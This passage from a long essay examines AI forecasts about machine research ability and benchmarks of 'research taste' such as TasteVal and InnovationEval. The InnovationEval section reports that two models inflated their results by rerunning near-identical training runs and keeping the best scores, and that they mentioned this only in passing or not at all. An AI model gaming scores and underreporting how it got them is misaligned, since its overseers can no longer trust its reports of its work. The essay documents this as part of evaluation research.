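| Evans, 2026: no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses | Overturned as worded |
| Machines propose null hypotheses less often than people | Standing for the models of the 2026 study |
| Machines' hypotheses are less varied than people's | True of the chat models in the 2026 study, not shown for its reasoning models |
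| Machines' hypotheses are worse than people's | Not settled; about equal in the one test that carried them out |

Hempel's claim is the hardest to judge. A language model is a mechanical procedure, and the 26 in the survey produced hypotheses for papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. That range is broad enough to count against the part of his claim about hypotheses. But the models had been trained on millions of papers in which people had already invented the concepts, so they did not work from data alone. None of the cases here includes a major new theory with its own concepts.

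Bao and colleagues conclude that framing the question and recognizing which results would matter "still remain the province of human scientists". Their survey gave every model a puzzle that a scientist had already found worth a paper, so it could not test whether a model can do either.

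## Dated forecasts that came too late or too early

Popper and Hempel never said when a machine might form a hypothesis. When a forecast does give a date, its error can be measured in years. Some forecasts about AI gave dates that were too late, and machines reached the milestone sooner. Others were too early, and the date passed without the predicted event. Both errors have sometimes appeared in a single questionnaire.

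### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run three large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The second followed in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023.

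The surveys asked when AI would be able to do certain tasks. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve showing how the probability rises over time, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, uses the median of the years that respondents gave for a 50 percent chance. The two methods can produce dates several years apart, and the table shows both.

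| Milestone | 2016, averaged curves | 2016, middle answer | 2022, middle answer | 2023, averaged curves | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 2034 | 2024–25 | 2032 | By 2033 | Not by 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2025 |
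| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Proofs in 2026, choice of theorems not yet |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics unaided | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 |
| Study a given machine learning question and write a paper fit for a leading conference | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2042 | No clear case |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | – | – | Earlier than in 2016 | Not yet |

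AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the first survey, so Grace and colleagues made the Go question harder. They asked about winning after about 50,000 practice games, their estimate of how many Lee had played. The self-taught 2017 version of AlphaGo played nearly a hundred times as many.

The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The 2016 survey's forecast was therefore about 25 years too late, though the median respondent in 2022 was off by only two years.

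The biggest errors concern research mathematics. Models began proving important theorems in 2026, 33 years before the first survey's date for the theorem milestone. But the milestone's full wording includes "generating the theorems to prove", so it is only half met. People had posed the problems the models solved, and nobody has yet shown a model routinely choosing its own theorems at that level, which requires more research taste than proving them.

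The 2023 question about long-standing problems was only about solving them. OpenAI's October 2026 release fits it closely, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits less well because Claude had human guidance. The forecast, made three years before the release, was 24 years too late.

Respondents in 2023 also got the order wrong. They expected AI to write a good machine learning paper first, then prove publishable theorems, then solve a famous open problem. AI solved famous problems first, while The AI Scientist's paper passed review only at a workshop. Respondents may have given too little weight to how easily a proof can be checked.

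### Their own job

In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to take over a truck driver's whole job in 10 to 13 years and a surgeon's in 31 to 46, depending on where the respondents had gone to university. They expected machines to be able to take over an AI researcher's job in 80 to 124 years.

Respondents who had studied in Asia gave inconsistent forecasts. They expected the automation of all jobs to take 104 years, but the automation of AI research, which is one of those jobs, to take 109. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years.

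The third survey asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Researchers may know about difficulties in their own work that outsiders miss, underestimate the difficulties in other people's work, or like to think of their own as special. The surveys don't show which of these explanations are right. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents gave an earlier date for their own profession, AI researcher, in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while their dates for surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants were later.

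The forecast for AI researchers cannot be scored yet. AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the job could count as automatable even if companies kept their researchers. But machines would have to do the entire job better and more cheaply than people, and writing most of a laboratory's code is only part of that job.

### How wording and timing changed the answers

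Small changes in a survey question moved the answers by decades. Respondents in 2016 thought machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* within 45 years, but that it would take 122 years to reach the same chance of machines being able to do every *job*. A job consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. In 2023 the two dates were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart.

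Forecasts also differed depending on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Some respondents gave the year in which the chance of the event would reach 50 percent, and others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. On the question about every task, the first group's answers in 2023 implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

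The answers changed less in response to news. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in the second. Over the next 14 months or so, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for every job moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Respondents revised their forecasts for particular tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the dates for 21 moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average change of one year.

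Between the first two surveys, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put similar questions to researchers in 2019 and got a date of 2060 for human-level AI. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076 despite three years of progress.

Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a reasonable-sounding number of years from the present rather than a particular calendar year. In 2016, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. Respondents in 2022 gave similar numbers, even though AI had already done some of the tasks. An AI program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT then met five milestones within about three months of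 the survey, though respondents had predicted they would take four to ten years.

This explanation is only partly right, since the typical date moved three years later over the six years between surveys. It would have moved six if forecasters had simply kept naming the same number of years ahead. But the explanation is still a reason for caution about round numbers in current forecasts of research taste. Hassabis and Agrawal's group both predicted about ten years. If they still say ten years in 2030, their forecasts will have reflected how hard the skill seems to them more than when machines will have it.

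The respondents also expected some milestones too soon. In 2016 they expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds in three years and to fold laundry as well as a shop employee in under six. Alexander counted neither as done by 2023. By his count, six of the 2016 milestones came earlier than forecast and six came later. In the 2022 survey, all nine milestones that could be scored had come early.

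The missed Angry Birds date does not prove that the forecast was too early. A milestone counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it within a year by trying, and perhaps none cared enough to try. Scores compiled in 2026 will also make long-range forecasters look more pessimistic than they may prove to be, because a forecast of 2059 can be shown to be too late at any time before then, but can't be shown to be too early until 2059 has passed.

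### Simon and Newell's ten years

The best-known forecasts that came too early are from Herbert Simon, whose programs later rediscovered scientific laws, and his colleague Allen Newell. By 1956 they had helped to build the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a chapter of a famous logic textbook. In 1958 they published four predictions for the next ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out
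- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a computer would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them

None of Simon and Newell's four forecasts had clearly come true by their 1968 deadline. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 29 years later, but it relied more on speed than on the humanlike rules of thumb they had expected.

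When the second prediction came true depends on what counts as "important" and as "discovery". In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but people had posed the problem. On a stricter reading of "important", the prediction came true only with the results of 2026, 58 years late. Researchers in Grace's first survey were asked about a similar but more demanding achievement, which came 33 years earlier than they predicted. Both groups seem to have relied too heavily on recent experience. Simon and Newell had just watched a program prove its first theorems, and the surveyed researchers knew how little had come of such programs since.

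The prediction about music is too vague to assign a date to, and the one about psychology has still not come true. Simon also wrote in 1958 that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of human beings", which the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) quotes in a post on AI hype. Simon's claim exaggerated what programs could do at the time, though AlphaGo later made the part about intuition much easier to defend.

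In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They could not in 1985, and they still cannot in 2026. Yet Simon did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage. That argument did not depend on the date, so the failed forecast does not refute it.

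### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months.

The first part was wrong for the software industry as a whole. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share at perhaps 20 to 30 percent in the company's own projects. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and uses them heavily, so the average company was probably further behind, and there is no sign that the whole industry reached 90 percent by September.

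At Anthropic, the result depends on what counts as code. The company's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more by a broad count, but the share of merged code had not clearly reached 90 percent by May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

The second part of the forecast cannot be counted as wrong, because "may" ruled nothing out. Neither part predicts anything about judgment, since people could still decide what to build even if both came true.

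### Goals and odds for 2028 and later

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two deadlines for automating research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company aimed to build an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

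OpenAI's evidence suggests that it met the goal in a modest sense. Its researchers still have to step in often, which fits the definition because an intern works under direction. But with such frequent help, it is unclear how reliably the system handles tasks that would take days. The definition also leaves out choosing the problem, so meeting it is little evidence of research taste.

OpenAI's 2028 goal, an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance AI and make it safer, could provide more evidence. If this system chooses its own research questions, as one press account expects, meeting the goal would count strongly against the idea that taste will remain human. If people keep choosing the questions, OpenAI could meet the goal without testing that idea. A goal also differs from a forecast because the company can miss it by changing its plans, or by deliberately slowing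 down for safety, without having misjudged what was possible.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Clark imagines telling a system to "Make a better version of yourself" and having it do so "completely autonomously". He said people have had to supply the ideas until now.

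This forecast is more relevant to research taste than the one about code, but a machine might fulfill it without great taste. A system that only made models bigger and fixed what broke could still produce a better successor. Clark also does not say how much better the successor must be.

As with the Olympiad odds, one outcome will not settle whether 60 percent was a good estimate. If a skeptic had said 10 percent, success would favor Clark's estimate over the skeptic's by six to one. Failure would favor the skeptic's by only nine to four, because Clark gave failure a 40 percent chance.

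An outside panel expects a broader milestone much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

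Clark and the panel could both be right, because AI research is only one mainly non-physical occupation, and the panel's milestone covers all of them, including law and teaching. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. But if Clark is right about 2028, machines that improve themselves might reach the panel's milestone sooner than the panel forecast, so it would be hard to be very confident in both forecasts.

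### A skeptic's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks (the roboticist who quoted Simon, not the author of *No Silver Bullet*) published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that events would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

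In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks scored seven more of his predictions before their dates arrived, leaving 19 open. One was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He now considers this prediction safe because nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks.

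Many of Brooks's correct forecasts give only the earliest year he thought something could happen, which makes his record look better than it would if he had named the year he expected. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2028 or 2090. Brooks admits that the robot will probably arrive much later than 2028, and that he was "way too optimistic" about research funding. Although he is a well-known skeptic, his "by" dates also tend to be too optimistic about machines that have to work in the physical world. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, and they do not.

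Brooks's scorecard offers less guidance on research skills because it made no predictions about them. The closest was his prediction of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context without falling into obvious patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025. That timing was roughly right.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo now appears to offer such a service. Brooks objects that remote staff sometimes instruct the cars, for example to ignore a traffic light during a power cut. He had already written in January 2019 that "driverless" ruled out a human driver "even operating it remotely". But Waymo's staff advise the cars and do not steer them, so his earlier wording does not clearly exclude the service.

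He agrees to count Waymo's cars for another prediction, that such services would not reach 50 large cities before 2028. That forecast is safe under either standard, but the one for 2032 holds only under the stricter one.

Forecasts about research will raise the same difficulty. Someone who had ruled out a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2030 could say that Claude's proof does not count because humans guided it for months. The forecast would have had to state how much human help a machine could receive.

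## Tests of choosing and reading experiments

If a test fixes in advance what people contribute, it can avoid disputes about how much they helped. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, people supplied the problem and usually a way to score the answer, and the machine had to decide what to try or predict what would work. These tests leave out the choice of problem, but they can compare machines with people on much of the work that follows.

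### How TasteVal works

A model can do badly at a research task because it picks poor experiments or writes poor code. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, separates these skills by giving them to different agents. The Researcher, who may be a model or a person, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Another model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself.

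All eight tasks come from AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar, unused task. In it, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts new text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and which pages are junk. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing, to provide a baseline for later choices.

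An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Thinking time does not count toward the 40 hours. The Researcher sees a score for each submission, but the final result comes from separate, hidden data.

Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each did 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading before starting. The baseline for each task was the best expert attempt, while each model's result was its average over six attempts. TasteVal therefore compares a model's typical attempt with the best of about three expert attempts, which favors the experts. But the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though many researchers now do. A person working with AI might beat either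 alone, as in chess.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a result divided by the compute a researcher needs to reach the same result. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model uses all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

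This comparison stops working well once a model beats the experts' best score, because it measures only how quickly the model passed that score, not how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result. For example, if Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.25 and a newer model needed half as much computing, its multiplier would be 2.5.

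### Faster, but not much further

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, with experts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
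| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of these models whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs enormously between them. The intervals also treat the expert attempts as fixed, so they don't account for chance in which experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives it almost the same multiplier, 2.25. On average, an attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

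The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months. At the recent rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without a similar acceleration.

The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows down during an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 95 points after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to reach 100. A model that finishes with 95 points has a multiplier of 0.25, while one that matches the expert throughout and finishes with 100 has a multiplier of 1, so a gain of 5 points quadruples the multiplier. Something like this may have happened between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, when the multiplier rose 2.7-fold and the final score rose 13 percent. The faster trend doesn't mean that models' discoveries are getting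 twice as good every three months, but it still matters to a company that is short of chips, because the company can get the same result with less computing.

### Noise and hidden scores

Training the same AI model twice usually gives slightly different scores, because training involves random choices. A good researcher has to measure these differences before trusting a small improvement. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time and proposed about 49. So a model may choose good experiments on average and still be worse than an expert at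 telling which results to trust.

More thinking may help models choose and read experiments. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to generate at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. Under this rule, it often wrote down a numerical prediction of the result and the conditions under which it would stop the experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

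The tasks also give the Researcher a reliable score, which real research often lacks. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version that hid the score and the method for calculating it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

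With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts were also never tested without a score, and would probably have done worse too. The multiplier of 0.54 compares a model without a score to experts who had one, so it probably understates how the model would do against experts under the same conditions. Still, it suggests that a model's results on a checkable task may overstate what it can do on a less checkable one.

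### Whether TasteVal measures taste

A common doubt about such tests is that a machine may find easy improvements but not hard ones. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer and a co-author cite a model by two METR researchers, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, that compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot. The robot is cheap and picks every apple up to a certain height. A person and the robot may each pick four apples, but the robot picks only low ones and cannot reach the higher ones. Iyer and the co-author conclude that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas.

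Jaffe and Sherburn accept part of this. They had a model classify the originality of 540 final submissions by the AI Researchers. A submission could follow an existing recipe, combine published components, change the structure of a component, or contain a component not found in the literature. None fell into the last category, "invented", and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn think progress on their tasks has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains require new ideas.

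The human submissions did not contain any inventions either. Twenty percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined published components and 8 percent changed a published component. The experts were also making easy improvements, and the best model made them faster. Inventions may be too rare to appear in a couple of dozen expert attempts of 40 computing hours each. A longer test might favor people, though Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that a larger budget would put the experts ahead. Recent models also keep improving for longer than older ones did. In the last 10 hours, 43 percent of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's.

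People who disagree about TasteVal may also mean different things by taste. Iyer and the co-author contrast Richard Hamming's view with that of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Hamming, who asked his colleagues what the most important problem in their field was, thought great research took courage and aesthetic vision. Nanda sees taste more as something people learn from experience, some from fewer examples than others. TasteVal fits Nanda's view fairly well, since a high multiplier requires learning a lot from few experiments. It hardly tests taste in Hamming's sense, because every task supplies the problem. The narrower name "experimental taste" therefore seems fair.

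To check whether splitting the work between two agents made the test artificial, Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it had when it could only describe experiments.

The distinction between experimental taste and research taste matters most when people use the results in forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how quickly AI might improve itself. The model's estimate of the chance that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes, among other things, that models are improving at choosing problems as fast as at choosing experiments, which TasteVal cannot test.

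### Choosing the next step in real work

TasteVal's tasks were written for the test. Anthropic instead used records from January to March 2026 of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

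Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance alone could move the second figure about 8 points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

In every case behind these figures, the researcher had made a poor choice, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of beating it. The figures therefore do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a baseline for comparing models. In a footnote, it reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, where the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

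The second set tested whether the judge simply favored other copies of Claude, and the result suggests it did not. It also gives a rough idea of how much the choice of moments matters. Suppose every decision in a project resembled one set or the other, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second. It would win half of all decisions only if more than two-thirds of them were detours. Researchers at a leading company presumably choose better than that, so letting the model make every decision would probably have made their work worse.

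The model might still be useful as a second opinion. If a researcher asked for its suggestion at every step, the suggestion would often be worse than the researcher's own idea, but the researcher could ignore it. During a detour, the suggestion would often be better. However, the researcher would have to recognize the detour while it was happening, and the judge could recognize it only because it had seen the end of the session.

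### Supervising a stronger model

Choosing one good step is easier than sustaining a whole project. In April 2026 Anthropic published results from a project in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves.

The result is measured as the share of a gap recovered, where the gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60 percent on a test and the strong model could reach 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week, which would mean a score of 64.6 in this example. The agents recovered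 97 percent, which would mean 79.4.

Anthropic says that people's only meaningful role was to choose the problem and the scoring rules. The agents designed every experiment and had to work with the results of their earlier choices, so this is stronger evidence of experimental taste than the next-step test.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. The computing cost about $18,000, which is not expensive for AI research. But some of the agents' lead may have come from trying more things rather than choosing better ones. TasteVal limits computing for this reason.

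The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents may have found methods that suited the project's particular models and scoring rules. An experienced researcher might have distrusted a gain that looked so specific, though the method the two people found might not have transferred either. The agents worked to raise the score, and the people who wrote it had to find out whether it measured what they cared about.

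### Predicting which idea will work

A researcher who can predict results can run fewer experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and removed the results. The task was to say which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

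Existing models were hardly better than a coin toss at predicting which of two research ideas would win. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9 percent of the time, even with help from a program that searched earlier papers. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs of ideas labeled with the winner, its accuracy on 1,585 new pairs rose to 77 percent. It could not have memorized the results, because at least one idea in each new pair had appeared after its training data ended. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the same idea when the order was reversed.

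Training the model on its own written reasoning did not help. It learned only when trained on outcomes without explanations, and Wen and colleagues describe the resulting system as a black box. This is more evidence that models can learn tacit knowledge if someone has recorded enough results.

Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). Picking the most accurate expert on each topic, after seeing who had done best, raises the experts' score to 27. The system did at least as well as the experts on this sample, but its lead of two to seven pairs could easily shrink or grow in another. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and a researcher would think for longer when deciding how to spend the next six months.

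The published ideas might also contain clues unrelated to their merit, such as how new or long they are. Wen and colleagues checked for many of these and found that the system relied on them only slightly. They also tested it on 33 comparisons, each between an existing method and an unpublished idea from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study that researchers had since carried out. It got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends beyond published work.

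Jaffe and Sherburn tested a harder version, in which models had to predict an experiment's actual score from its description and the results so far. They collected 1,173 experiments from TasteVal and repeated some of them to measure how much of the outcome was due to chance, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models had closed about half the gap between this limit and the accuracy of guessing that each experiment would score the same as the last. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier, so models are probably getting better at experiments mainly in other ways.

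### Matching a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a test from October 2026, required something closer to a real discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model received 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, 75 times as much as for an attempt at TasteVal. The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

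On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15 percent when the two are compared after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. The full report of the same title, Owen (2026), puts Fable 5 at 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If luck typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about one and a half points above the average, even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did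 not mention its own. Fable 5.1 may have failed to repeat experiments in TasteVal because it didn't notice that a gain could be luck, whereas both models here recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores.

A lack of ideas was only part of the failure. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on text about SDPO, but neither matched it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several bad results. People had already shown that the method works, so Fable 5.1 either misinterpreted those results or missed a mistake in its implementation.

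These results look much worse for machines than TasteVal's, but the two tests set different standards. TasteVal's experts each made one attempt at a new problem. SDPO's inventors published it because it worked, and nobody knows how many other researchers spent as much computing on ideas that failed. Epoch AI did not ask people to try the same task under the same conditions, so Sol's 15 percent does not mean that it was 15 percent as good as a typical researcher. The result also comes from a single task. Sol was behind the best expert attempts on TasteVal too, with a multiplier of 0.59. Later models overtook those attempts, but they already knew about SDPO, so Epoch AI would need a newer human invention to test whether they could come up with such a method themselves.

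## Tests of choosing problems and proposing ideas

TasteVal could score its models because people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. No program can score the choice of a problem in the same way. Researchers who test it need an observable proxy for a good choice, such as how often other papers cite the work, what a field went on to study, or which proposals experts prefer. A model can do well on one proxy and badly on another.

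### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat citations as a measure of how the scientific community judges an idea. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they built about 720,000 pairs from the same field and period in which one paper had clearly more citations. They trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to read the titles, abstracts and dates and pick the more cited paper, rewarding it when it was right. In tests, the model sees each pair in both orders and must pick the more cited paper both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

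| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from all fields, through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Conference submissions, ranked by review score | 76.8% | 88.5% |

Some of what the judge learned carries over to later papers and other fields, though the judge already had much of the skill before this training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the first test without such training. The task is also easier than choosing a problem, because the abstract of a finished paper usually reports the results.

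Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker, which reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version for 81.5 percent of the starting papers. When an untrained judge gave the rewards, the figure was still 73 percent. Since 50 percent would mean no improvement, most of the gain did not depend on learning from citations. The evaluators were three other language models, so the generator may have learned to write ideas that language models rate highly rather than good ones. Nobody carried out the ideas, a limitation Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

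The main objection to citations is that they favor fashionable work. Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that citations reflect a laboratory's visibility and the prestige of a journal or conference more than the quality of the research. In one example that Tong and colleagues print, the judge's reasons for its choice include "citation momentum".

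Tong and colleagues partly answer this objection. They tested the judge on pairs linked to the same professor and on pairs matched by topic, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so an author's fame cannot be the whole explanation. But two papers on one topic can still differ in how timely they are, and the papers from 2025 had less than two years to collect citations. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity attracted little notice until 1900, so a judge trained this way in 1870 would have learned to rate it low. If many laboratories used such a judge to choose projects, they would also concentrate on the topics it rated highly and cite each other, which would make its predictions look better than they were.

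### What a field did next

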